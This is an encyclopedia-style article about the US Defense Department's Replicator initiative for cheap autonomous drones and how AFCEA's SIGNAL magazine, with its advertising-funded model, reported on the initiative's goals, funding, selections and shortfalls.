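# SIGNAL magazine's coverage of the Replicator initiative and attritable autonomous systems

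## The Replicator initiative and the magazine that reported on it

Replicator was a US Defense Department initiative to give American forces thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other machines within two years, each able to do at least part of its work without a human at the controls. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023. SIGNAL wrote about it that November. The magazine is the official publication of AFCEA International, an association whose members include military officers, civil servants and the companies that sell technology to them, so many of its readers had a professional stake in what Replicator would buy and from whom.

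### The announcement

Hicks told industry about Replicator before most of the Pentagon had heard of it. The National Defense Industrial Association (2023) had scheduled her keynote for 8:20 on the Monday morning of its emerging technologies conference in Washington. DefenseScoop quoted the target as "multiple thousands, in multiple domains". Hicks gave the department 18 to 24 months to field that many attritable (roughly, cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems, which set a final deadline of late August 2025. She gave no exact number, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* noted, so either two thousand or nine thousand machines would arguably have met the goal.

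Replicator was a response to China. In a follow-up speech on 6 September, summarised in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks described China's advantage as mass, meaning more ships, missiles and forces. Replicator was meant to counter this with a different kind of mass, using machines that The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quoting Hicks, described as "small, smart, cheap, and many". They would supplement the department's large, expensive platforms, which it meant to keep.

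*DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains the military reasoning. If a force spreads its combat power over many inexpensive machines, losing one matters little, and the enemy has far more targets to find and hit. The enemy may also have to fire an interceptor missile that costs much more than the drone it destroys. This cost advantage lasts only while the drone is cheaper than whatever brings it down, and a defender with guns or jammers can reverse it.

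Replicator followed Ukraine's example. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukrainian forces were using as many as 10,000 low-cost systems a month, so they could have used Replicator's entire two-year target in a single month. The comparison slightly overstates Ukraine's advantage, since drones for the Pacific have to cover much longer distances, and the briefing lists range among the open questions about the systems the Pentagon chose.

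In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and Sherman say Hicks announced a number before any product had been chosen because they had watched colleagues water down other leaders' ideas and wanted no chance of that here. Aaron Sherman, Hicks's speechwriter, favoured the name, with the replicators of *Star Trek* in mind. Senior officials across the department had agreed a charter for the committee that would run the effort, but it left out both the name and the choice of attritable autonomy as the first subject. The offices of the service secretaries received the full speech the evening before. Some people in the Pentagon complained afterwards, and Hicks and Sherman, who have their own record to defend, take the complaints as evidence of the culture they were trying to change.

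Reporters covering Replicator in the autumn of 2023 had a target, a deadline and a rationale, but no list of products. Hicks approved the first systems that December, but the department did not publicly name any of them until May 2024. It kept most of the others secret to avoid helping Chinese intelligence.

### What "attritable" and "autonomous" mean

The Pentagon called the machines "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems, or ADA2. "All-domain" covers air, land, sea, undersea and space.

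The Defense Department and the Air Force have used "attritable" for uncrewed aircraft that are "routinely reusable, but built affordably", so that a commander can tolerate putting them at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes that definition. An example is a scout drone that normally flies home but is cheap enough for a unit to risk over enemy air defences. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), a report from a Defense Department information centre, puts such aircraft on a spectrum from expendable systems, which the user intends to lose, to crewed aircraft, which the user plans to get back.

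Nobody has settled how cheap a system must be to count as attritable. In 2020 the Air Force suggested $2 million to $20 million per aircraft. The Army has also used the term for its Launched Effects drones, and its fiscal 2025 budget request works out to about $501,000 for each of those. The top of the Air Force's range is about forty times the Army's figure. The House Armed Services Committee complained in 2024 that the definition "remains ambiguous" and, according to the Congressional Research Service, ordered the department to explain in dollars what each service meant by it. Small Wars Journal (2026) was still citing the committee's complaint in an article proposing a new definition.

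Replicator did not make the term "attritable" any clearer. One of its first selections was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or a drone that flies into its target and explodes. The user can sometimes recover one that has not found a target, but it is designed for a single trip, so by the definition above it is closer to expendable than attritable. In practice, the initiative seems to have used "attritable" for almost anything the military could accept losing. The vagueness was also useful. Hicks and Sherman recall a service leader asking for a definition that would not conflict with that service's other modernisation plans, which suggests people could see that the choice of definition might affect budgets.

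A machine is autonomous to the extent that it carries out a task without a person steering it. Hicks's example was a self-piloting ship. The term doesn't specify who decides to fire a weapon, a question that the department's Directive 3000.09 addresses. Swarming, in which many machines coordinate to carry out a mission, is more ambitious. Hicks also asked the September audience to imagine floating, solar-powered pods of sensors, ground vehicles hauling supplies, and satellites launched scores at a time. The systems the department later confirmed were more ordinary: small aircraft, loitering munitions, uncrewed boats and counter-drone systems.

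### From a commander's need to a purchase

Replicator was a way to speed up purchases that the armed services mostly had under way already. It was not a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a purchase with its own approved line in the defence budget. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use, describes the selection process in *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023).

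Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct American forces in a war with China, first named the missions it needed help with. The services then nominated systems they had in development that might fit. A new committee, the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, weighed the nominations against a set of criteria and decided which to accelerate first. Hicks co-chaired it with Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They were paired because Grady could approve military requirements, while Hicks could direct money and remove policy obstacles.

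The group's charter limited it to serious operational problems that several services shared and that the department was moving too slowly to solve. Commanders had to need a solution within the department's multi-year planning cycle, and commercial technology had to offer some prospect of a faster one. The group would work on one problem at a time, in 18-month sprints.

It first met on 28 September 2023 and then roughly every quarter. Between meetings, DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a working group that met about once a month. Hicks called DIU the "engine room". Staff there and elsewhere in the department worked out how many units a factory could build, estimated what each would cost and looked for existing contracts that could be used for the order. When an approval stalled, they pressed whoever was holding it up.

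Replicator gained most of its speed by having offices work at the same time. According to Hicks and Sherman, the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to identify a need and select something to meet it, because each office waits for a memo from the one before. Under Replicator, the offices joined a secure call together and confirmed the requirement during the call. The steering group made its first selections less than four months after the announcement.

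Choosing systems quickly is easier than delivering them quickly. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. The timetable did slip, according to one former defence official, who put deliveries by summer 2025 in the hundreds.

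The services bought the systems and put them into units, partly because Senate appropriators distrusted programmes that the Pentagon's central offices controlled, and partly because Hicks thought a centralised effort would leave little behind once it ended. DIU advertised for new products where the services had gaps, starting with uncrewed aircraft, but it was not in charge of all the Pentagon's cheap drones. Hicks and Sherman list the belief that it was in charge of them all as a common confusion of the first months.

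In September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, applied the same process to defence against small drones. This effort became known as Replicator 2, and the original as Replicator 1. Both continued after the change of administration in January 2025, though other organisations had taken them over by that autumn.

### AFCEA and SIGNAL

AFCEA, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, dates from 1946. ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association* page, which collects its tax filings, lists it under business leagues and chambers of commerce, with 2024 revenue of $26.1 million and expenses of $25 million. AFCEA's membership brochure, *Turning Purpose Into Impact*, counts more than 30,000 individual members, over 1,700 corporate members and about 140 local chapters. Officers and officials pay no registration fee at its flagship conferences,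 and companies get what the brochure calls "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers".

AFCEA members receive SIGNAL every month. AFCEA's *2024 Media Planner*, a brochure for advertisers, gives an average circulation of 32,067 for fiscal 2023, the year of the Replicator announcement. The *2025 Media Planner* gives 31,250 for the next year, and the *2026 Media Planner* (2026) gives 33,500.

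SIGNAL's media planners describe its readers using a 2020 survey of members and subscribers. About 91% of the audience had a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds took part in buying decisions. Half of the active-duty military readers were officers. Among readers in industry, 34% had retired from the military or government into similar private-sector work, and 20% were chief executives, presidents or vice presidents. These numbers need some caution because they come from sales brochures and predate Replicator by three years. The planners also differ on one figure. The web version, AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Planner*, says that 50% of the whole audience "are active duty military officers", rather than 50% of the active-duty readers.

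The survey also shows that these readers buy cybersecurity, cloud services, networks and software tools. It does not list drones. So the parts of Replicator closest to SIGNAL's core audience were probably the software and communications that connect the machines. The magazine's 2024 editorial calendar also included autonomous systems as a theme, and its 2025 calendar included uncrewed underwater vessels and a "robotics revolution" that covered swarms.

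Membership and advertising each pay for part of this. A full-page colour advertisement cost $9,350 in 2024 and costs $9,800 at 2026 rates. Companies can also buy a two-page feature in the magazine "on the topic of their choosing" for $16,500, up from $15,750 in 2024. One of SIGNAL's professional writers interviews the company's experts for the feature, and the price includes rounds of editing. Online, 400 to 600 words of sponsored content cost $1,900, and AFCEA requires the content to be "not promotional in nature". For $6,825, a SIGNAL journalist interviews a company's executive on video, and the magazine's website carries a summary article.

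Many trade magazines fund themselves this way, and a price list is not evidence about what a reporter wrote in any one article, but it is a reason to check whether a particular SIGNAL piece is staff reporting or was paid for by a company. AFCEA describes the journalism as "unbiased" and "informed". It also ends *About SIGNAL Media*, its page explaining the magazine's purpose, by inviting readers to see how SIGNAL can help with their "marketing objectives".

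As of late 2026, AFCEA's staff page lists one vice president, Sandra Jontz, in charge of both editorial and advertising, as well as production and marketing. Jontz was a journalist for more than two decades and covered several wars for the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. Kimberly Underwood, who directs the online news and reports on the Air Force, Space Force and Congress, has also hosted more than 100 webinars and about a dozen of the videos with technology executives. Underwood joined in 2017, before Hicks announced Replicator, but the present editor in chief, Nuray Taylor, took over on 1 October 2026.

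AFCEA's other main activity is running conferences. It holds about 15 events a year, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA*, and SIGNAL covers them. One of the magazine's journalists supports that coverage as part of the job, its newsletter carries event reports, and AFCEA hands out the magazine at the door. For $6,825 per event, a company can sponsor the daily recap email sent to everyone who registered, which includes the company's logo and a 120-word piece of its own. Exhibitors can buy an $18,000 package that includes one of the two-page paid features.

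The event closest to Replicator's subject is TechNet Indo-Pacific, which AFCEA holds in Honolulu. It drew 4,618 people in 2025, of whom 44%, or about 2,000, came from military and government organisations. The event gives a reporter on this beat useful access to officers and officials, and AFCEA, its host, is also the reporter's employer.

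## What SIGNAL reported about Replicator's goals and industry's part

SIGNAL's report on Replicator came from the 2023 edition of TechNet Indo-Pacific. Of five SIGNAL articles on drones published since that autumn, one names Replicator, two others use the word "attritable", and none does both. This small sample is weak evidence of how often the magazine covered the initiative, since AFCEA lists other SIGNAL stories, including *U.S. Navy Saildrones On* and *DOW, Army Advance Secretary's Main Priority: Autonomy*.

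### Rear Admiral Ruttenberg's keynote

The article that names Replicator is AFCEA's *Indo-Pacific*, subtitled *The Stakes Could Not Be Higher*. It reports Rear Admiral Eric Ruttenberg's opening speech at the conference in Honolulu on 7 November 2023, ten weeks after Hicks's announcement. Ruttenberg was reserve deputy commander of the Pacific Fleet, the Navy's part of Indo-Pacific Command. In the line under the headline, SIGNAL presents him as a spokesperson for the whole command.

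Replicator takes up two sentences. In the first, SIGNAL reported that the initiative would deliver autonomous systems in several domains "at necessary and critical speed". In the second, Ruttenberg said Indo-Pacific Command actively supported it. SIGNAL then introduced DIU with the word "additionally", as though it were a separate subject, and described it as the liaison between commercial technology companies and the department. A reader new to the story would not have learned that DIU was running Replicator.

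Ruttenberg said the Pacific Fleet and DIU's joint work included "large diameter UAVs", a control architecture for unmanned systems (a common design for commanding different machines), autonomy, and "edge role modeling", which SIGNAL did not explain. SIGNAL spelled out UAV as "unmanned aerial vehicles", but Ruttenberg may well have said "UUV" (unmanned underwater vehicle), since "large diameter" is an odd way to describe an aircraft and the Navy sorts its underwater vehicles by diameter. SIGNAL did not report which of these projects, if any, belonged to Replicator.

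The fleet was also experimenting that quarter with Australian forces, using unmanned systems for undersea and anti-submarine warfare, and planned more experiments for fiscal 2024. Ruttenberg complained that the size and complexity of such experiments often held them back.

The useful part of the speech for the companies in the room was probably Ruttenberg's list of what the fleet wanted: unmanned systems, command and control, resilient communications, and autonomy for individual platforms and missions. He also asked industry to help the fleet make decisions faster by using data to check what its equipment could do and where the gaps were. He connected these requests to the joint fires network, which he said helped the fleet choose targets and direct weapons in contested seas and skies. Apart from the drones, these were familiar topics for SIGNAL's readers.

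In return, Ruttenberg accepted a duty to give industry "a clear set of problem statements up front". He was vaguer about what the military would buy. On price, he said only that the department believed unmanned systems might prove cost effective. He liked to imagine them as "small, lethal and in great numbers". SIGNAL had covered the idea of large numbers two years before Replicator; AFCEA's *See SIGNAL Media Coverage of West 2021* (2021) includes a story headlined *U.S. Navy Needs Abundant Quantities of Unmanned Vessels*.

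The article gives no target number, deadline or unit cost, and Ruttenberg is the only person it quotes. SIGNAL could easily have repeated Hicks's target and deadline, but she did not estimate the unit cost until 21 November, two weeks after Ruttenberg's speech. She put it in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon to Pick Replicator Contenders in Next Three Weeks*. On 30 November, about three weeks after Ruttenberg asked companies to "unlock your creativity", the Defense Innovation Unit told them where to bring the results by announcing a technology summit for early 2024 and saying it would invite commercial proposals for unmanned systems in December.

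Clark (2023), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, noted in testimony for a House hearing on 19 October, titled *Can It Work?*, that Pentagon officials had "said little about Replicator" beyond its basic aim. Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD’s Replicator Initiative*, told the same subcommittee that the idea might seem compelling but was "perhaps lagging or reactive", given what cheap drones had already done in Nagorno-Karabakh and elsewhere. In November, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press story, warned in its summary of "immense technological and personnel challenges".

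SIGNAL's reporter had only to report what an admiral had said that morning. The magazine's journalists covered the three-day conference live, and AFCEA's *Technet Indo-Pacific 2023 Coverage* (2023) lists eight more of their stories, on subjects from China's space programme to AI hype. That pace left little time to interview sceptics. The story is therefore decent evidence of what the Pacific Fleet wanted industry to hear, but it offers little evidence about whether Replicator could meet its goals.

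### Checking a speech against a budget

SIGNAL reported that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the audience at the WEST naval conference in February 2024 not to risk a human being where a machine could do the job "better, faster and cheaper". AFCEA and the US Naval Institute host WEST in San Diego each year.

In AFCEA's *The Navy Adopts Drones, Slowly* (2024), SIGNAL reported the admiral's speech alongside a Navy budget report, which showed that the service expected few new unmanned platforms to enter its inventory in fiscal 2024. The Navy had plans for more, but they were still in development. The headline reflects the budget more than the speech. The article is much more useful to a company deciding whether to build a factory than the Honolulu article, because it shows how few drones the Navy was getting as well as a senior officer's support for them.

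The budget was an imperfect test. Paparo said the fleet would carry out many experiments "quietly", so that an adversary could not prepare a counter, and hinted that the most valuable capabilities might stay classified, in which case a public budget would not show them. Scott (2024) led with the secrecy when reporting the same speech for the defence publisher Janes. The Navy had also drawn up its fiscal 2024 request before Hicks announced Replicator, so the figures probably don't reflect the initiative in particular. The SIGNAL article did not mention Replicator, although Paparo's fleet was among the initiative's intended users.

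### What companies wanted to know

Replicator mattered to start-ups mainly because it promised large orders. The Pentagon will often pay a young company to build a few prototypes, but investors won't fund a factory until the company has a production order or at least a good chance of one. Andrew Metrick, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, heard this complaint from investors. He told Albon (2023), in *Defense Innovation Unit to Host Replicator Technology Summit*, that the Pentagon had improved at funding research and prototypes but was "absolutely terrible at getting it out into the field in numbers".

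Secrecy made it harder for Replicator to provide that reassurance. Defense Daily's *DIU Officials Outline Replicator Selection, Funding And Future Work* reported that after the department chose its first systems, DIU officials in San Diego explained why they would not name them. The secrecy had sound military reasons, but a company that does not know what the Pentagon has picked will find it hard to judge what it might pick next.

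The department was more open about wanting new suppliers. In a statement quoted by Warrior Maven, it said the first selections came from "several traditional and non-traditional vendors". A non-traditional vendor is a company that has done little or no conventional defence contracting. The phrase does not show how the money was divided, and would be accurate even if almost all of it went to established contractors.

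By late 2024 the Pentagon was also seeking software. *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), a November announcement carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, included "critical enabling software" alongside systems that companies could produce in quantity. Thousands of drones from different manufacturers are of limited use if each needs its own operator and screen.

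### The software panel at WEST 2025

A panel at the WEST conference discussed Replicator's software on 28 January 2025, seven months before the initiative's deadline. AFCEA ran a page of SIGNAL's coverage from the conference. Two other trade outlets, Breaking Defense and GovCIO Media, published rather different stories about the panel.

GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Ramps Up Tech Development for Replicator Program* (2025) is mostly about speed. Rear Admiral Seiko Okano, who led the Navy's information warfare systems command, described two-week sprints in which operators tried the software, found what did not work and told the developers on the spot. The developers changed it and everyone went again. Rear Admiral Christopher Sweeney, who directed the Navy's integrated warfare office, said sailors had started "plugging all kinds of stuff together" and had got further than expected. Okano added that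 the Navy should keep its slower, traditional process for things like nuclear submarines. (GovCIO Media also twice called the drones "attributable", which suggests the Pentagon's vocabulary had not fully caught on.)

In Breaking Defense's *Military services need to ‘sync up’ Replicator software, Navy official says* (2025), the same two admirals sound much less satisfied. Sweeney said the Navy could not have every fleet commander buying separate software and robots. "We're not organized correctly," said Okano, who blamed incentives that reward some Pentagon programme managers for meeting cost and schedule targets but give them little reason to make their data useful to another service.

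Chris Brose, chief strategy officer of the defence company Anduril, wanted the government to be "more assertive". He proposed a "government reference architecture", which would record what software the Pentagon was buying and set out how the pieces should work together, from target recognition to the behaviour of whole groups of machines. The proposal also reflected industry's wish for clarity, since developers who know the standard can build to it without guessing. Anduril sells autonomy software, so it also had a commercial interest in what such a standard would contain.

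Both reports could be accurate, since small teams can improve software every two weeks while the services that employ them fail to coordinate. But someone who read only GovCIO Media's report would have been much more optimistic about Replicator's prospects that winter. Enthusiasm was common at the conference, as the title of Axios' *U.S. Navy leaders agree* (2025) indicates. Admiral Stephen Koehler, by then commander of the Pacific Fleet, spoke there of a technological tipping point.

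### Cheap drones without the Replicator name

SIGNAL examined the economics more closely in AFCEA's *Swarms and Strategy*. The feature is undated but probably appeared in 2024 or later, since it uses a market estimate for 2023. Its sources are Allan Evans, chief executive of the drone maker Unusual Machines; Dan Javorsek, chief technology officer of the drone software company EpiSci; and Geir Dullerud, who directs an autonomy centre at the University of Illinois.

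Evans judged whether a drone is attritable by what it replaces. A small first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, replaces a mortar round, so it has to be very cheap. A large fixed-wing drone replaces a missile or a big artillery shell, so an army can pay more for it and still afford to lose it. This test is more practical than the Air Force's price band, although a drone that replaces a mortar round will not return.

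SIGNAL gave prices of $100 to $1,000 for portable drones in Ukraine and up to $2,000 in the United States. Between 10% and 50% of attack drones of this type succeed in Ukraine, and electronic interference causes most of the failures. The cost per successful attack therefore ranges from $200, for a $100 drone that works half the time, to $10,000, for a $1,000 drone that works one time in ten. Evans argued that a weapon can be "60% as good" if it costs 10% as much, which is six times the effect per dollar, provided the buyer can make and launch enough of them.

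Evans regarded manufacturing as the main obstacle. Ukraine gets components from larger suppliers and spreads final assembly across many places, which makes production harder to disrupt. Evans and Javorsek both work for companies that could gain from demand for drones. Dullerud was more cautious and said planners would benefit from better tools for predicting where drones will be most effective. SIGNAL noted that there was little historical data on which to base such predictions. This gap is awkward for a programme like Replicator, which chose a quantity before it chose products.

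The Navy was using similar language in February 2026, when Admiral Daryl Caudle, chief of naval operations, presented a new strategy at WEST. In AFCEA's *What the Navy's New Hedge Strategy Means for Industry* (2026), SIGNAL reported that the Navy wanted to add undersea systems, affordable defences against drones, and "attritable and easily replenishable" unmanned boats to its main fleet. Caudle asked "traditional and nontraditional vendors alike" to move fast, and called the strategy a "clear and bright demand signal". Companies had wanted such a signal in 2023, but a speech does not guarantee orders, and the detailed plan behind the strategy is classified.

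This time SIGNAL asked people from industry for their reactions, which were favorable. Mark Kenny, a retired rear admiral at the naval technology company Ultra Maritime, had served alongside Caudle. Kenny understood Caudle to want companies to invest more in research and development, with longer contracts to follow, which would leave them with much of the early risk. The others worked for Cisco, ManTech and Appian. None of the four companies is a drone start-up, so the article has no reaction from the newcomers Caudle was trying to attract. The toughest question came from an audience member, who said the Navy was the only service without an AI strategy. Caudle replied that it had one that was dated but still valid, and admitted, "We're not there yet."

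One newcomer, Adam Scheer of Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, spoke at the 2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit, another event that AFCEA co-hosts. SIGNAL reported in AFCEA's *Experts Call for New Approaches To Combat Global Drone Threat* (2026) that Scheer argued private investment "really helps buy down the government's risk". He noted that the Navy and the Army had launched online marketplaces for uncrewed boats and aircraft in the same week, and praised the Navy for using its marketplace to seek a boat that could carry any payload. Scott Menoher, intelligence director of a government counter-drone task force, wanted companies to keep adapting their products after delivery. That would suit a start-up with a steady contract but be expensive for one still waiting for its first large order.

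## Replicator's funding and deliveries

Replicator needed money to place large orders, but at first it had none of its own. On 6 September 2023, nine days after announcing the initiative, Hicks said it would not need any new funding, according to Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won’t Need New Funding*. The department was looking for existing programmes whose production it could increase. This made Replicator easier to start because Congress did not have to approve a new request, but it left unclear which other purchases the department would reduce to pay for it.

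### The October 2023 hearing

A House subcommittee took up that question on 19 October. Its chairman, Mike Gallagher, said he had first thought a crash programme should replicate the long-range missiles the military already knew it needed in the Pacific. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), records his worry that munitions would end up as "bill payers" for drones.

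Clark thought the worry was justified because a department that needs money quickly looks for accounts it has not fully committed, and munitions are an easy target. But when Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what should come first, Clark said it might be worth buying slightly fewer missiles to get the drone effort started, as a hedge against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, the most supportive of the three witnesses, would have taken the money from ground forces and short-range tactical aircraft instead.

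Clark also thought Replicator addressed "the wrong problem". China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets for less than it would cost the United States to hit them, so he saw little point in matching it machine for machine. He wanted drones that let commanders keep trying new tactics. That requires machines from different makers to exchange data and work under a common control system, and Clark expected the Pentagon to leave this work to the services, which had a poor record at it. The admirals at WEST made much the same complaint fifteen months later.

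Greenwalt's doubts were mostly about time. He said the Pentagon takes almost eight years to decide on a programme and get money for it, and then about eleven more to produce something usable. Congress had already provided ways around these delays. The department could sign a type of contract called an "other transaction" in perhaps 30 days, without protests from losing bidders. It could also move money first and notify Congress afterwards. Greenwalt thought Replicator could succeed if it used such tools, but said the odds were "pretty much stacked against success".

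Clark said industry was not ready to build the drones, because the Pentagon had bought so few unmanned systems that companies were waiting to see whether demand would appear. Greenwalt had spoken to manufacturers who wanted to expand but relied on parts from outside America and its allies. Scharre compared a drone to a flying smartphone and said its supply chain also runs through China.

The Pentagon had no witness at the hearing to respond to these points. Clark and Khanna both credited the hearing with prompting officials to start briefing people about Replicator. The department later selected software as well as vehicles, which at least addressed Clark's point about integration, and tried to shorten the approvals that worried Greenwalt. It never fully answered Gallagher in public. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still found little public information about what Replicator's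 funding might mean for other programmes.

SIGNAL's report of Ruttenberg's speech, given nineteen days after the hearing, left out the question of who would pay.

### Where the money came from

On 11 March 2024, Hicks said the department aimed to spend about $1 billion on Replicator across fiscal years 2024 and 2025, with half in each year (DefenseScoop, 2024). Congress had still not passed the defence budget for fiscal 2024, which had begun five months earlier. According to C4ISRNet (2024), Pentagon comptroller Mike McCord said Congress could include the first $500 million in the delayed budget, or the department could ask the defence committees for a reprogramming, which moves money Congress has already approved from one purpose to another.

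The appropriations package provided $200 million for Replicator, and the department sought another $300 million through a classified reprogramming request, according to Inside Defense's *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process*. An official said Replicator "wasn't in the '24 budget when we asked for it". In May the department announced that it had secured about $500 million for the year.

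The accounts differ on the source of the $300 million. The department's statement, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), linked it to the fiscal 2024 appropriations bill, while the Congressional Research Service lists it as a fiscal 2023 reprogramming request. Both give a total of $500 million. The department then requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025, and the research service still described that sum as a request eleven days before the fiscal year ended. The first $500 million is therefore much better established than the full $1 billion.

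Hicks's promise of "no new funding" held only in the narrow sense that reprogramming adds nothing to the total defence budget. Replicator still needed Congress to provide money for it by name. It also needed the committees' goodwill while some members were complaining that they could not find out what they were paying for.

SIGNAL's report from WEST on the Navy's slow adoption of drones covered a speech given a month before Hicks announced these sums. The report compared an admiral's enthusiasm with the number of drones the Navy expected to receive. It did not cover Replicator, for which the same comparison would have been very useful.

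### Illustration: what $500 million buys

Replicator's target looks easy to meet if each machine costs tens of thousands of dollars, the bottom of Hicks's price range, and difficult if each costs hundreds of thousands. The table assumes that the department spends all the money on machines.

| Average price per machine | Bought with $500 million (secured) | Bought with $1 billion (planned) |
|---|---|---|
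| $50,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| $300,000 | about 1,670 | about 3,330 |

If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the first $500 million was enough only if the average price was at most $250,000. The limit would have been lower because the initiative also had to pay for software. If a fifth of the money was spent on things other than machines, the average could not exceed $200,000. A few expensive boats would raise the average quickly, since one $1 million boat costs as much as twenty $50,000 drones.

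The budget was plausible for a force made up mostly of small aircraft, but tight for one that included many larger vessels. The department kept the mix secret, so neither Congress nor a trade reporter could have worked out which kind of force the money was for.

### Selections and deliveries

The Department of Defense announced its first Replicator selections on 6 May 2024 in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities*, which named only one product, the Switchblade 600. Deliveries began soon afterwards. Hicks confirmed them without saying what had arrived or where it had gone, according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says*.

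On 7 August Hicks said that the first military units had finished their training and were operating Replicator systems "in multiple regions of the world". She also asked Congress for its "trust", according to the headline of Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now*. At the hearing ten months earlier, Khanna had asked what the witnesses would want to see within a year. Greenwalt had replied that troops should have the equipment in their hands and be suggesting improvements, at a scale large enough to matter. Hicks could now show that troops had the equipment, but she gave Congress no public number for judging the scale.

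Defense Daily's *Hicks*, a report on the same appearance, noted that industry was waiting to see whether the services would ask for programs of record in the fiscal 2026 budget. Replicator's own funding was planned for two years, and a factory needs customers for longer than that. Hicks had told reporters in March that the significant investment would come later, from the services, once Replicator had lowered the barriers.

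The second selections followed on 14 November 2024, in the announcement published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. By September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had confirmed four products by name across both rounds: the Switchblade, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and Performance Drone Works' C-100. Only three companies made these four products, although the secret part of the list may have been more varied. The department had reportedly also chosen Anduril's Dive-LD, an undersea vehicle. Seven companies were supplying software for autonomy and control.

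Hicks left office in January 2025 with seven months left in the timetable. That month, Robertson (2025) questioned whether the effort would last in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Replicator 2, the counter-drone phase, reportedly got as far as the selection of finalists in July. On 27 August 2025, the day before Replicator's second anniversary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources into a new organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

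### Hundreds by the deadline

The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of Replicator systems by the summer of 2025, well short of the goal of "multiple thousands". T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator 1 at DIU until a few months earlier, gave that figure to Inside Defense. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that he also said the goal had been on track when he left. The Congressional Research Service attributes its count of "only hundreds" to one unnamed former defence official. That official could be Allen or somebody who spoke to the same people, so the two reports may not be independent, although Allen had good reason to give a higher number if he had one.

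If the department had spent the whole $500 million on fewer than 1,000 machines, they would have cost more than $500,000 each on average. That price is possible under Hicks's estimate but seems high, since most of the known products are small aircraft. More likely, many of the machines ordered had not yet arrived, or the department had not spent all the money. Orders are valuable to manufacturers, but Hicks had promised to field the systems, and commanders in the Pacific could not use drones that had not been delivered.

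The Wall Street Journal reported technical faults in some of the systems, which would be a more serious problem than late delivery because a faulty system counts as delivered but adds little to the force. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many systems had faults and whether the makers could fix them. In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into matters including whether the chosen systems could cover Pacific distances and cope with bad weather. The research service described the investigation as still under way in September 2025.

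A panel at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discussed the results on 21 August 2025, a week before the deadline. The host described Replicator as "just one element" of a larger change (Brookings, 2025). Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* summarised the problems that speakers thought remained: integrating the machines, working out how to fight with them, and preparing troops to operate them. Clark had raised the first two in 2023.

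Hicks and Sherman defend Replicator mainly as a change in the Pentagon's buying process. They draw lessons about setting goals, aligning incentives and learning from feedback, according to the summary that accompanies their history. Despite his doubts, Greenwalt had called changing the buying process the better and more radical idea in the initiative.

The defence is partly reasonable. Replicator showed that senior officials could push a decision through quickly when they focused on it. But Scharre had warned the subcommittee that earlier successes, such as the armoured vehicles rushed to Iraq, each needed the defence secretary to intervene in person. To show that the Pentagon had changed, Hicks and Sherman would need evidence that fast buying continued without someone like Hicks pressing for it. They would also need to separate Replicator's influence from that of the war in Ukraine, which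 was giving militaries a reason to buy drones. Hicks chose the target and the deadline, so it is fair to judge the initiative by them.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

By late 2025 the Pentagon had folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which works with US Special Operations Command. A commentary in Defense One (2026) described Replicator as "limping along" by then, and attributed this to criticism in Congress, inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home. Company leaders who had worked with the initiative told The Washington Times (2025) that cheap drones had radically changed warfare, so they at least did not take the programme's end as evidence against the idea behind it.

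DAWG began with $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of what Replicator had secured for 2024. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

The headline number is misleading, partly because much of the money was never meant for DAWG's own projects. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it covered "all unmanned efforts" across the department, including training and maintenance. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down that $53.6 billion: $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that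 lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel.

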